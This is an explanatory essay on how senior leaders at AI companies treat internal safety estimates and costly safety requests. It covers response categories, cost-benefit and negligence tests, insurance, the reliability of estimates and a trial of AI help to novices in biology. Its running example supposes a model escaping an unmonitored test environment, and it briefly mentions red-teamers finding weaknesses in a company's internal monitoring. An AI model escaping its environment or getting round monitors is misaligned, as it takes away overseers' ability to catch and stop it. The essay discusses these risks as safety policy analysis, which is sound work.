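# How senior leaders at AI companies respond to internal estimates that call for large safety spending

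## What an internal risk estimate asks of senior leaders

Companies that build advanced AI systems employ people to estimate how dangerous those systems are and what it would take to make them safer. Their findings go to senior leaders, the executives and board members who can commit or refuse company resources. The leaders may fund all of the work the staff ask for, fund part of it, postpone it, reject it or never respond. Many of the possible harms would fall on people outside the company rather than on the company itself.

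"Frontier AI" usually means the most capable general-purpose AI, which can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Frontier AI companies develop these systems, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. California set a legal definition in a 2025 law, SB 53. According to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the law covers models whose training takes more than 10^26 computing operations and places extra duties on developers that earn more than $500 million a year.

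An evaluation tests what an AI system can do or tends to do, in order to judge its risk. For example, a company might test whether a model can break into a practice computer network. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, which tests AI models, companies plan to run evaluations during training and before and after release. A mitigation is a measure that lowers a risk, such as monitoring, access limits, security work or further training.

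A safety framework is a company's published rules on which risks it tests for and which safeguards each risk level requires. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Most frameworks rest on "if-then" commitments. For example, if a model turns out to give novices meaningful help in making a biological weapon, then the developer will tighten security, restrict access and monitor usage.

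Companies' safety frameworks leave many decisions about spending open, although in principle they settle them in advance. Bengio and colleagues point out that the frameworks seldom contain explicit numerical limits on risk, unlike risk rules in aviation or nuclear power, and that no established mechanism exists for checking a developer's decision to accept a risk before release. Someone inside the company therefore still has to judge whether a model has reached a threshold, whether the safeguards are good enough, and whether to spend money on dangers the framework leaves out.

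### The risk and the bill

A safety request normally combines two staff judgements. The risk estimate covers how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. The effort estimate covers the money, computing power, people and time needed to test for that risk and reduce it.

A leader can accept the risk estimate and reject the effort estimate without contradicting herself. She might agree that there is a one-in-fifty chance of a serious accident and still think that the proposed remedy costs too much, or that a cheaper one would do nearly as well. She might also think that a less careful rival would fill any gap her company left, so the sacrifice would not make the world safer. She can be right or wrong on each of these points without disputing the danger. Conversely, a leader who thinks the risk is tiny may fund the measure anyway because it is cheap or because customers like to hear about it.

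Public argument about AI companies tends to confuse accepting a risk estimate with accepting the spending needed to reduce the risk. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that those who build AI sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before the decade is over. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he added that he had heard executives express the same fear in private. If he is right about the executives, they accept an extraordinarily high risk estimate, but that doesn't mean they accept any particular amount of spending to reduce it. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) describes employees who were still trying that same week to persuade their top executives to pause.

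A large safety effort takes staff and computing power as well as money. The engineers who know how to build safeguards for an AI system are often the ones a company wants on its next product, and a bigger budget won't quickly produce more of them. Evaluations and monitoring need the same chips as training and serving customers. If the monitor is itself an AI model that reads everything another model does, it uses additional computing power every time that model runs.

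Safety work also takes calendar time, and money sometimes cannot make up for lost time. Bengio and colleagues judge that a coordinated effort to protect a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) from theft could deliver some improvements fairly quickly, but that secure buildings and hardware supply chains would probably take years. A company that holds a model back for more testing may also lose revenue as customers leave for a competitor that did not wait.

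Money may well be the easiest of these resources to find at a firm that spends hundreds of millions of dollars to develop one model, so it matters which of them a leader grants. An executive who approves ten new hires and refuses any delay has been generous with staff, but if the request was for time, the hires may not help at all.

### One request and what can happen to it

A hypothetical company is about to run a long series of tests on a new model. In each run, the model works on hard tasks by itself for hours, using software tools. The safety team believes that with the existing logs, staff would discover an escape from the test environment only after it had happened. The team asks for live monitoring of every run, with the power to stop a run midway. Building this will take eight engineers six weeks and delay the release by six weeks.

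*Acceptance* means the leaders assign the eight engineers, move the release date and hold the test runs until the monitoring works. If any of these is missing, the team has received less than it asked for.

*Partial acceptance* might mean a two-week delay instead of six weeks, with monitoring only for runs that have internet access. This could be an excellent decision if nearly all the danger comes from those runs, because the company would get most of the safety for a third of the delay. It could also be close to worthless, if a model escapes by finding a way onto the internet from a run that was supposed to be offline. Leaders can't tell which is true from the fraction of the budget they granted, so someone has to redo the risk estimate for the smaller measure.

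*Deferral* means that the leaders agree to the monitoring but schedule it for after the release. A real deferral has a date or a trigger, and a person responsible for it. In this example, even a real deferral amounts to refusing the monitoring, because the test runs it was meant to protect will be over by then. A delay of a few months might do little harm with a measure that takes years, such as a more secure data centre.

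In *overruling with reasons*, the chief executive considers the request and says no. She writes that the test machines have no route to the internet, so the risk is lower than the team believes, and that taking six weeks would lose the company a major contract. These may be bad reasons, but the team can respond to them. For example, an engineer can check whether the machines really have no route to the internet.

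In a *non-response*, leaders don't decide on the team's request. The team sends it twice and gets a meeting, but the meeting is postponed. The test runs start on schedule, as they would have after a refusal, so for many purposes both can be called dismissal. Unlike a refusal, though, a non-response leaves the team no reasoning to correct and nobody who has to defend the outcome.

The *unfunded promise* is easy to mistake for acceptance. The leaders agree to the monitoring, perhaps in front of the whole staff, and add it to the quarterly plan, but the engineers stay on their old projects and the release date does not move. With deferral, staff at least know the work is waiting, whereas an unfunded promise leads everyone to believe it is under way, and the safety team stops asking. A similar gap exists in companies' public promises. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of earlier voluntary commitments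 on AI that found uneven fulfilment across measures.

In *bypassing*, unlike the earlier versions, the safety team never gets the chance to write an estimate. A product manager labels the new model a minor update, which exempts it from safety review, and the test runs begin without anyone having asked how risky they are. The senior leaders may have ordered this, tolerated it or known nothing about it. There is no request to refuse and no document for an investigator to find later. In a milder form, reviewers get two days for work that takes three weeks, so a review takes place but doesn't produce a real estimate.

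A case can move from one of these categories to another. A deferral becomes non-response if its date passes without comment, and a near miss can quickly lead leaders to accept a request they had ignored. Press reports may also use these labels differently. In September 2026 the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had "ignored" two employees who warned by e-mail about poor monitoring of test runs, a request similar to the invented one. But according to the same report, which DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* reproduces, the executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. Because they gave a reason, their response looks more like overruling, provided that they actually weighed the warning before answering.

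### Judging acceptance by what arrives

Acceptance, partial acceptance, deferral and the unfunded promise can all begin with an executive saying, "We take this very seriously and we are going to do it." On the day she says it, an observer cannot tell which of these responses will follow, and she may not know either.

A sensible test of leaders' response is whether they committed the resources, which can be judged by whether the engineers were reassigned, whether the release date moved, and what share of the test runs had live monitoring. Statements are a poor substitute because they are easy to make and come before the company spends the money. Executives are also addressing several audiences, including staff they want to keep, regulators, and investors. According to the Irish Times article, both OpenAI and Anthropic were planning to sell shares to the public.

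The test should also include timing, since eight engineers who arrive in week seven can't help with runs that ended in week six. And the company must have accepted the expense or delay *because of* the estimate. If late chips delay the release by six weeks and the monitoring gets built in that time, the safety team has been lucky, and the leaders have not shown what they would do when safety and schedule conflict.

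By this standard, withholding a product is better evidence than giving a speech. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in late September 2026 because of its researchers' security concerns. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached professional users on 17 November, about seven weeks after the announcement (Exame, *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas*, 2026). Only OpenAI can know how much business it lost in between.

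None of this measures whether the spending made anyone safer, because a company can provide everything its staff asked for and then find that they asked for the wrong thing.

### What outsiders get to see

Almost everything described above happens in private e-mails and meetings. The public learns about it through a few channels, which provide different kinds of information.

Refusals become public through people who are unhappy about them. Some leak to the press, like the employees who told the New York Times about the unmonitored tests, and others resign. According to the Irish Times, after Coxon's posts one Anthropic employee wrote to colleagues that "Jacob took the group chat public", which suggests that such worries can circulate inside a company long before outsiders hear them. A few weeks later, David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit and argued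 in The Atlantic that AI companies should run like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). Lawsuits can also expose refusals, because a court can force a company to hand over its internal messages.

Such evidence is often vaguer than it first appears. A resignation letter about the fate of humanity seldom mentions a specific request, how much it would have cost and who refused it. In November 2026 Axios drew on more than two dozen sources to report that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI considered some unreleased models too dangerous to release. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*, relaying the story, notes that the employees feared their leaders would put profits ahead of safety, and that the Axios report did not name the employees. Their fears are worth knowing about, but they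 don't show what leaders have done.

When a company accepts an internal risk estimate, the public usually learns of it from the company itself. OpenAI has listed its own training pauses, and Exame reported that Anthropic told Axios it had postponed a stage of training to strengthen safety. Companies choose when to disclose these decisions and how to describe them. One exception is the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra, which the Wall Street Journal reported before OpenAI confirmed it.

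Publicly known cases can show how a costly safety request succeeds or fails, but not how often, because a great many decisions may never become public. One manager approves three weeks of extra testing and nobody thinks to announce it. Another refuses, and the employee moves to a different project. Without these cases, a count can be badly misleading. Suppose staff at each of two companies make 100 costly requests. The first company grants 80 and announces four of them, and five of its 20 refusals leak. The second grants only 40 but announces ten of them, and five of its 60 refusals leak. The public concludes that the second company is more careful, even though the first granted twice as many requests.

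There has been some movement towards openness, though Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in April that AI companies were becoming less transparent as their models grew more powerful. Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its models and lets outsiders examine some of them. METR has reviewed several, and one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found new weaknesses. SB 53 makes some disclosure compulsory. According to *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the largest developers must publicly disclose the results of their catastrophic-risk assessments, any involvement of outside evaluators, and the steps they took under their own frameworks. They must also send a state agency their assessments of the risk from using models internally. An earlier draft would have required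 independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

These duties all concern the risk estimate, so a company can meet them without revealing what its staff said the remedy would cost or how the leaders answered. The public still depends on employees to disclose that. SB 53 gives those employees some protection by requiring companies to keep anonymous channels for concerns about catastrophic risk and barring retaliation against people who use them, as Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* explains. But the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* objects that a whistleblower would have to show that such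 a risk is foreseeable and material, when an honest belief is normally enough. An engineer whose request for six weeks of monitoring was refused or ignored would often struggle to show this, particularly if the monitoring was supposed to provide the evidence.

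## When a large safety expense is worth its cost

Whether leaders should grant a request like the one for live monitoring depends on how much harm it would prevent and what the company would give up. A short rule compares the two: spend the money if the fall in the probability of harm, multiplied by the loss the harm would cause, is greater than the cost of the measure. With ΔP for the fall in probability, L for the loss and C for the cost, the company should spend when

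ΔP × L > C

The rule uses the reduction in probability because most safety measures don't remove all of the danger. The cost includes everything the company gives up, including spending on salaries and chips and sales lost during a delay.

A hypothetical AI company can buy a safety measure for $500 million, including the cost of delay. Its staff estimate that the measure would cut the chance of a disaster from 2% to 0.5%. The disaster would cost the company itself $10 billion in lost business, fines and repairs, so cutting its chance by 1.5 percentage points would save the company $150 million on average. A leader who considers only the company's finances would not spend $500 million to save that much.

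Now suppose the disaster would cost society $100 billion, of which the company would bear $10 billion and other people $90 billion. The measure is then worth 1.5% of $100 billion, or $1.5 billion, which is three times its cost. It is worth buying if a disaster would cost more than about $33 billion, which is $500 million divided by 0.015.

### Right for the company, wrong for everyone else

The leader who refuses has done the arithmetic correctly and may fully believe the risk estimate, but she has left out $90 billion of losses because the company won't have to bear them. Economists call such a loss an externality. Even a measure that removed the entire 2% risk wouldn't change her mind, because it would save the company only $200 million in expected losses.

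Some of those outside losses may fall on competitors. When Anthropic applied in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, it warned investors that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. So a careful company's safety spending also protects its rivals, who pay nothing for it.

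A company can also choose to count other people's losses, and some companies are legally required to give them some weight. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the firm as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests with the interests of the people its conduct affects. But "balance" doesn't specify how much a stranger's dollar should count. In the example, the measure is worth buying only if the directors count outsiders' losses at about 26 cents on the dollar or more, because $10 billion plus 26% of $90 billion is roughly $33 billion. In the filing, Anthropic also told investors that delaying or withholding a model for more testing could hurt its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

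### What liability and insurance would change

If courts reliably made the company pay for all the harm it caused, its own loss would be $100 billion and a purely selfish leader would buy the measure. Partial liability would have the same effect if victims recovered a little over a quarter of their $90 billion loss.

However, a company can't pay out more than it has. If the invented company is worth $25 billion, that is the most it can lose, however large the court's award. 1.5% of $25 billion is $375 million, so it still refuses the safety expense. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists being judgment-proof among the forces that make firms careless, along with the hope of a government bailout.

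The largest AI companies could pay for a lot of damage. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, says Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, enough to cover the disaster in the example but not one ten times as large. He also says the company has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, so others besides the victims would have a claim on that money.

Insurance can make a company more or less careful, depending on how the insurer sets the premium. If the premium is the same whatever precautions the company takes, the company has less reason to take any, a problem known as moral hazard. But an insurer that prices the risk properly would charge at least $2 billion to cover a 2% chance of a $100 billion loss, and $500 million once the safety measure had cut the chance to 0.5%. The company would save $1.5 billion in premiums by spending $500 million on the measure, so it would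 in effect receive the benefit that the measure brings to society.

Trout argues that insurers can reduce harm in this way because they can also monitor their clients, refuse cover and fund safety research. He thinks the government would have to require AI developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through one specialised insurer. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an insurance startup, so he has an interest in the answer, but he also explains when insurance makes matters worse.

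Nobody currently sells enough cover, though. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that the reinsurer Munich Re offers a policy against errors by AI models with a limit of up to $50 million. If the invented company bought that policy, the safety measure would cut the fair premium by 1.5% of $50 million, or $750,000, far less than the measure's $500 million cost. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes the filing as saying that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may be able to cover a catastrophic incident. Insurers are also excluding generative AI from ordinary policies, and by mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 such exclusions across 49 American states, according to a review cited in Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*.

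Insurers often run simulation tests before they sell a policy, so even a small insurance policy can give leaders an outside check on their staff's risk estimate. However, it does very little to change whose losses the leaders count.

### The Learned Hand formula

American negligence law contains a version of the same rule, which Judge Learned Hand stated in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). Hand had to decide who should pay for the *Anna C*, a barge that sank in New York Harbor with a cargo of flour. A tug's crew had adjusted the ropes that held a row of barges to a pier, and the barges broke loose. The *Anna C* drifted into a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in it. Two nearby tugs had pumps and could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak. The man responsible for the barge had gone ashore 21 hours earlier and had no good excuse.

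Hand wrote that a barge owner's duty depends on the probability P that the barge breaks away, the severity L of the injury if it does, and the burden B of adequate precautions. The owner is liable if B is less than P times L. He held that the company should have had someone aboard during working hours and so had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

In the AI example, B is $500 million. It makes more sense for P to be the fall in probability, as in the rule above, than the full 2% risk. P times L is then $1.5 billion, so the company is negligent. Taken literally, the formula uses the full risk, which makes P times L $2 billion and leads to the same conclusion. But it would also find the company negligent over a different $500 million measure that cut the risk only from 2% to 1.9%, preventing just $100 million of harm on average.

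Hand's L also includes harm to other people, since a loose barge is, in his words, "a menace to those about her". So a company could not defend itself by showing that the measure would have lost it money. If courts applied the formula dependably, the leader's calculation would change and she would buy the measure. Without it, she faces a 2% chance of a $100 billion bill, or $2 billion on average. With it, she pays $500 million and keeps a 0.5% chance of losing the company's own $10 billion, for an average total of $550 million.

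This depends on a court getting the numbers right after the disaster, on victims being able to prove that the missing measure would have helped, and on the company having the money. Hand offered the algebra rather tentatively and thought that custom might sometimes settle the matter. He also wrote that the barge "must not be the bargee's prison", recognizing that a precaution can restrict people's freedom as well as cost money.

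### The British test of gross disproportion

Under the British test of gross disproportion, a company may refuse a safety measure only if its cost far exceeds its benefit. The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), in which the Court of Appeal considered whether a mine's operator should have secured the roof and sides of a road in the mine. Lord Justice Asquith wrote that the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it, and can refuse if the risk is insignificant in comparison. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, reads this as a deliberate bias towards safety, which should grow as the risk grows.

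HSE has no fixed formula for what counts as "gross", but some of its inspectors start from a rule of thumb that HSE gave to the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. The rule allows for costs of up to three times the benefit for risks to workers, two times for low risks to the public, and ten times for high risks to the public.

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* works through the example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure another 340. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 per year, and the plant will run for 25 years. HSE multiplies the probability by the money value of each death and injury and finds that removing the risk entirely is worth £9,283. Even if a strong bias towards safety multiplies that figure by ten, the company might have to spend only about £93,000, because the risk is so small.

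The measure would cost the invented AI company a third of its benefit to society, so the company would have no case for refusing it. With a factor of ten, the company would have to buy the measure at any price up to $15 billion. If the price stays at $500 million, the same factor lowers the break-even loss from about $33 billion to $3.3 billion, so even the company's own $10 billion loss would justify the measure.

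The test also matters when leaders prefer a cheaper version. If the company could cut the risk from 2% to 0.7% for $200 million, it would prevent $1.3 billion of harm, a net gain of $1.1 billion. The full version's net gain is $1 billion, so the cheaper one is better under the plain rule. HSE would require the option that leaves the least risk, provided that its cost isn't grossly disproportionate. The company would therefore have to pay another $300 million to prevent a further $200 million of harm. HSE justifies this bias partly as protection against imprecise estimates, though the extra spending may look wasteful if the estimates are exact.

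HSE's rules on costs are also strict. It doesn't matter whether a particular company can afford the measure. Production that a shutdown postpones doesn't count as lost, so an oil company that stops work on a platform can count only the interest on its late income and some running costs, since the oil is still in the ground. An AI company would have a better argument for counting lost income, because a model goes out of date even if nobody uses it. The company would never recover much of the income it missed during a delay. But it would still have to show that it could not have done the safety work during a planned gap in its schedule.

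The company also could not defend itself by pointing out that its competitors do no better. HSE says that a practice can be universal in an industry and still not be good practice, so it gives industry custom less weight than Hand did.

The legal basis for this approach is weaker than the regulator's confidence might suggest. SHP, a British health and safety magazine, notes that *Edwards* was a personal injury claim and predates the 1974 act that now governs workplace safety. HSE says that no court has authoritatively settled which factors make a cost grossly disproportionate. It also wrote its guidance with chemical plants and oil platforms in mind, so applying it to AI is an analogy.

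Companies often set a much tighter limit on security spending. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies a 2002 result about information security, by the economists Gordon and Loeb, to AI agents. Under broad assumptions about how spending reduces the chance of a breach, the best amount to spend never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss. Society's expected loss in the example is 2% of $100 billion, or $2 billion, so the limit is about $740 million, which is more than the measure costs. The company's own expected loss is $200 million, so its limit is about $74 million.

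The 37% figure is based on the assumption that each extra dollar buys less safety than the one before, so executives shouldn't apply it to every expense. A single $1 billion project that would eliminate a $2 billion expected loss is worth funding, even though it costs half as much as the loss.

### When to pay for a test first

Leaders often don't know whether a safety measure will work. They can fund it anyway, reject it, or pay for a test first. The value of information is how much they can expect the test to improve their decision.

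Suppose the $500 million measure is equally likely to cut the risk by 3 percentage points or not at all. Let the starting risk be 4%, higher than before, so that a 3-point cut is possible. Society's loss is still $100 billion. The average cut is still 1.5 points, which is worth $1.5 billion, so buying the measure without a test brings an average gain of $1 billion after subtracting its cost.

A perfect test would tell the leaders in advance whether the measure works. Half the time it does, and they buy it for a gain of $3 billion minus its $500 million cost, or $2.5 billion. Otherwise they spend nothing. Their average gain is $1.25 billion, compared with $1 billion if they buy the measure without testing it. The test is worth the $250 million difference because it gives them an even chance of saving $500 million on a measure that doesn't work.

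A leader who asks for proof that a safety measure works before buying it is therefore justified if the test costs less than $250 million, counting any delay and any extra danger in the meantime. If the test costs more, she should buy the measure untested.

The test also has to be accurate enough to change the decision. Suppose it is right 80% of the time, whether or not the measure works. After a bad result, there is still a 20% chance that the measure works, and 20% of $3 billion is $600 million. That is more than the measure costs, so the leaders would buy it whatever the result, and the test is worthless. At 90% accuracy, a bad result does justify refusal, and the test is worth $100 million. When the possible loss is very large compared with the cost of the measure, a mildly discouraging result is not enough reason to refuse.

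Even if it were perfect, the same test would be worth nothing to a leader who counts only the company's own $10 billion loss. If the measure works, it saves her company 3% of $10 billion, or $300 million, but it costs $500 million, so she would refuse it whatever the test showed. This may be the most worrying consequence of the gap between company and social losses, because a company that counts only its own losses will underspend on finding out how dangerous its systems are, as well as on making them safer.

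Waiting for more evidence isn't always worthwhile, even from society's point of view. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and capabilities research. In the versions Gan tested, fixing the shares before anyone knows how well safety research works loses little, unless the safety work also makes the AI more capable. A related paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), finds that keeping risk under a limit takes less away from customers when there is stronger evidence about how productive safety research is. Both results come from theoretical models rather than observations of companies, so they mainly help in working out which facts would matter.

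### Objections to the arithmetic

The most obvious problem is that nobody can measure the probabilities. There is no past data on an AI disaster that has never happened, and an employee who writes "2%" might have written "0.5%" or "8%" on another day. Expert surveys don't help much. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the exact question.

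But leaders only need to know which side of the break-even point they are on, not the exact probability. If the loss to society is $100 billion, a $500 million measure is worth its cost when it cuts the risk by more than half a percentage point. The staff's figure of 1.5 points could be three times too high and the measure would still break even. HSE asks companies for this kind of check, known as a sensitivity analysis, and warns that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more.

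If the estimate of the loss is also three times too high, the benefit falls to about $167 million and the measure fails the plain rule, though a British inspector using a factor of ten would still find it justified. If honest estimates of the risk reduction range from a hundredth of a percentage point to five points, the arithmetic can't settle the question, and a good test may be the best thing to buy. Refusing the expense also requires a guess. A leader who refuses and claims to be acting for society is betting that the measure would prevent less than $500 million of harm.

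Another worry is that an employee could justify any safety budget by describing a big enough catastrophe. American agencies value a life at around $10 million when they write safety rules. The United States has roughly 340 million people, so a disaster that killed them all would cost about $3,400 trillion. The $500 million measure would then be worth buying if it lowered the probability of that disaster by one in seven million. Nobody can estimate a probability that precisely, and at that scale the measure might just as easily increase the risk by mistake.

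The rule is still useful because the company has to choose among measures. If all of them pass, leaders can rank them by how much risk each removes per dollar and start at the top. A measure that removes one part in seven million would rank far below one that removes 1.5 percentage points.

Jones shows that the amount worth spending can be finite even when everyone's life is at stake. He multiplies the size of the risk by the value of people's remaining lives and by how well spending reduces the risk. Using deliberately low figures for each, he finds that society should spend about 1.8% of its income on reducing existential risk from AI. In most scenarios, his fuller model justifies spending at least 1% of GDP a year, or around $850 per American, without giving any weight to future generations. In some scenarios the right amount is zero, mostly when the risk is low and spending does little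 to reduce it. Staff therefore still need to show that their measure works, even when the potential loss is enormous.

Leaders can also avoid the problem by not converting catastrophe into dollars. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* reports risk and the cost to customers separately, and discusses a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to cap the existential risk each company may run per month, for example at 1%. Choosing the cap still requires a judgement about how much safety is worth.

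The most serious objection is that people lose benefits when safety work delays a useful system. The $500 million in the example includes the company's lost sales, but customers usually get more from a product than they pay for it, and a delay takes that away too. Suppose customers lose another $700 million. The full cost is then $1.2 billion, and the measure is still worth buying for its $1.5 billion benefit, but it wouldn't be if customers lost more than $1 billion. On the other hand, some of the company's lost sales may go to a competitor, and those are not a loss to society.

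The British test leaves this objection out almost entirely, because HSE tells companies not to count costs that fall on other people. That rule may be sensible for a chemical plant, where a short shutdown rarely deprives the public of much. It is harder to defend for a system that might speed up medical research. Jones cites his earlier finding that if AI reduces mortality, society can reasonably accept fairly large risks to get it. The reply is to include those lives in the calculation too, by estimating how many would actually be lost to a delay of six weeks or three months.

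Safety work also doesn't have to delay more capable models. In Gan's model, a company can instead take the computing power from its customers, who get less service for a while but still receive each new capability on the original date. Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe if the company proceeds at full speed. Moving computing power from customers to safety research, with the largest shift early on, cuts that to 51%. Over 18 months, customers lose about two months' worth of service. When the assumed risk starts at 25%, the same approach cuts it to 14%. Gan describes these figures as a conditional scenario rather than as estimates of the real danger, but they do separate the resources needed for safety work from the losses caused by finishing later, which executives can easily confuse.

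## How far staff estimates can be trusted

The $500 million measure is worth buying only if staff are roughly right about its cost and how much risk it removes. Researchers have studied cost and time estimates for decades, mostly in ordinary software projects. They have much less evidence about estimates of AI risk, some of which have been too high and others too low.

### Estimates of cost and time

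People tend to underestimate how long their own work will take, even when they know that similar work took longer in the past. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described this "planning fallacy" in 1979. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their theses. On average, the students guessed 34 days and took 55. When asked to imagine everything going as badly as possible, they still guessed only 49. The researchers found that people picture the steps of their plan instead of looking back at earlier projects, and explain away earlier delays. People didn't underestimate how long other people's work would take.

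Software teams make similar errors. In *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation*, Moløkken and Jørgensen compared ten surveys of 36 to 598 respondents each. Between 60% and 80% of projects ran over budget or over schedule, and the average overrun was 30–40%. At that rate, live monitoring work estimated at six weeks would take about eight. But none of the surveys used a random sample, and many relied on managers' own accounts. Moløkken and Jørgensen also doubted a famous estimate by the Standish Group, a consultancy, that the average cost overrun was 89%. Standish refused to explain how it had chosen its sample.

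The usual overrun may not apply to a safety team inside an AI company. Jørgensen (2014), in *What We Do and Don't Know about Software Development Effort Estimation*, reports that underestimates are most common when firms compete on price, because customers tend to pick bids that are too low. In-house projects don't show this tendency, and staff sometimes overestimate. So leaders shouldn't automatically add 30% to a safety team's estimate, unless they asked several teams for proposals and chose the cheapest.

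A bigger danger is the occasional project that runs far over its estimate. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) compared estimated and actual costs for 4,677 IT projects. The median project cost what its planners expected, but the average project cost 1.8 times as much, because a minority had enormous overruns. A later *Author's clarification* (2023) counted 495 projects, about one in ten, that cost more than double the estimate. The worst was a small job budgeted at $1,500 that cost $425,000. Actual overruns may be worse, since the data leave out cancelled projects and only 29 of the 367 firms approached agreed to take part.

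Flyvbjerg and colleagues think these extreme overruns happen because the parts of an IT system depend on each other, so one faulty part forces changes in the rest. Live monitoring would have to work with the test machines, the logs and the model's software tools, so it could easily run into this problem.

Projects can also run late without going over budget. In *Overspend?*, Budzier and Flyvbjerg (2013) found that the typical project among 1,355 public-sector IT projects stayed within its budget but took 24% longer than planned. Such delays matter a great deal when a safeguard has to be ready before a series of tests begins.

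Errors like these are rarely a good reason to refuse a measure whose benefit far exceeds its estimated cost. If the $500 million measure cost 1.8 times the estimate, or $900 million, that would still be well below its $1.5 billion benefit to society. But a measure with the same benefit and an estimated cost of $1.2 billion would not be worth buying after an ordinary 30% overrun, which would raise its cost to $1.56 billion.

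### Estimates of risk

Companies sometimes rate a model as high-risk as a precaution, before anyone has proved that it is. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against helping people make biological and similar weapons. It had not established that the model needed them but could not rule that out. OpenAI did the same with ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, while saying that it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

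AI models had started to beat specialists on written tests, which was one reason for caution. According to a METR (2026) post by a researcher who helped run the trial described below, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Companies could no longer point to poor test scores as evidence that their models were safe. But a good score doesn't show that a beginner using the same model could do the work in a laboratory.

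In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether access to AI models helps novices with laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a laboratory on tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals and equipment but no instructions, and the staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

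The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five without AI (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

However, so few people succeeded that the result is very imprecise. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. They calculate that, with the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

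Some results suggested that AI helped. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and 69% of its members succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial provides little evidence about later models, or about people who are better at using them. Four in ten members of the AI group never uploaded a picture for the AI to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case. On the other hand, the participants had an equipped laboratory and all the materials they needed, which a real attacker would have to obtain. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight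 and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI did better than novices who had only the internet, and even better than experts, but those tasks took place on a computer.

The models in the trial included Claude Opus 4 with its safety classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous requests) switched off. So Anthropic's precautionary rating may have been stricter than the model deserved. I would be wrong to call it a mistake on this evidence, 

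because the trial could easily have missed a real effect, and its results came nine months after the model's release. According to METR, the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, while companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. METR's answer is to run such trials about twice a year and to build safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed, since good ones take months to develop.

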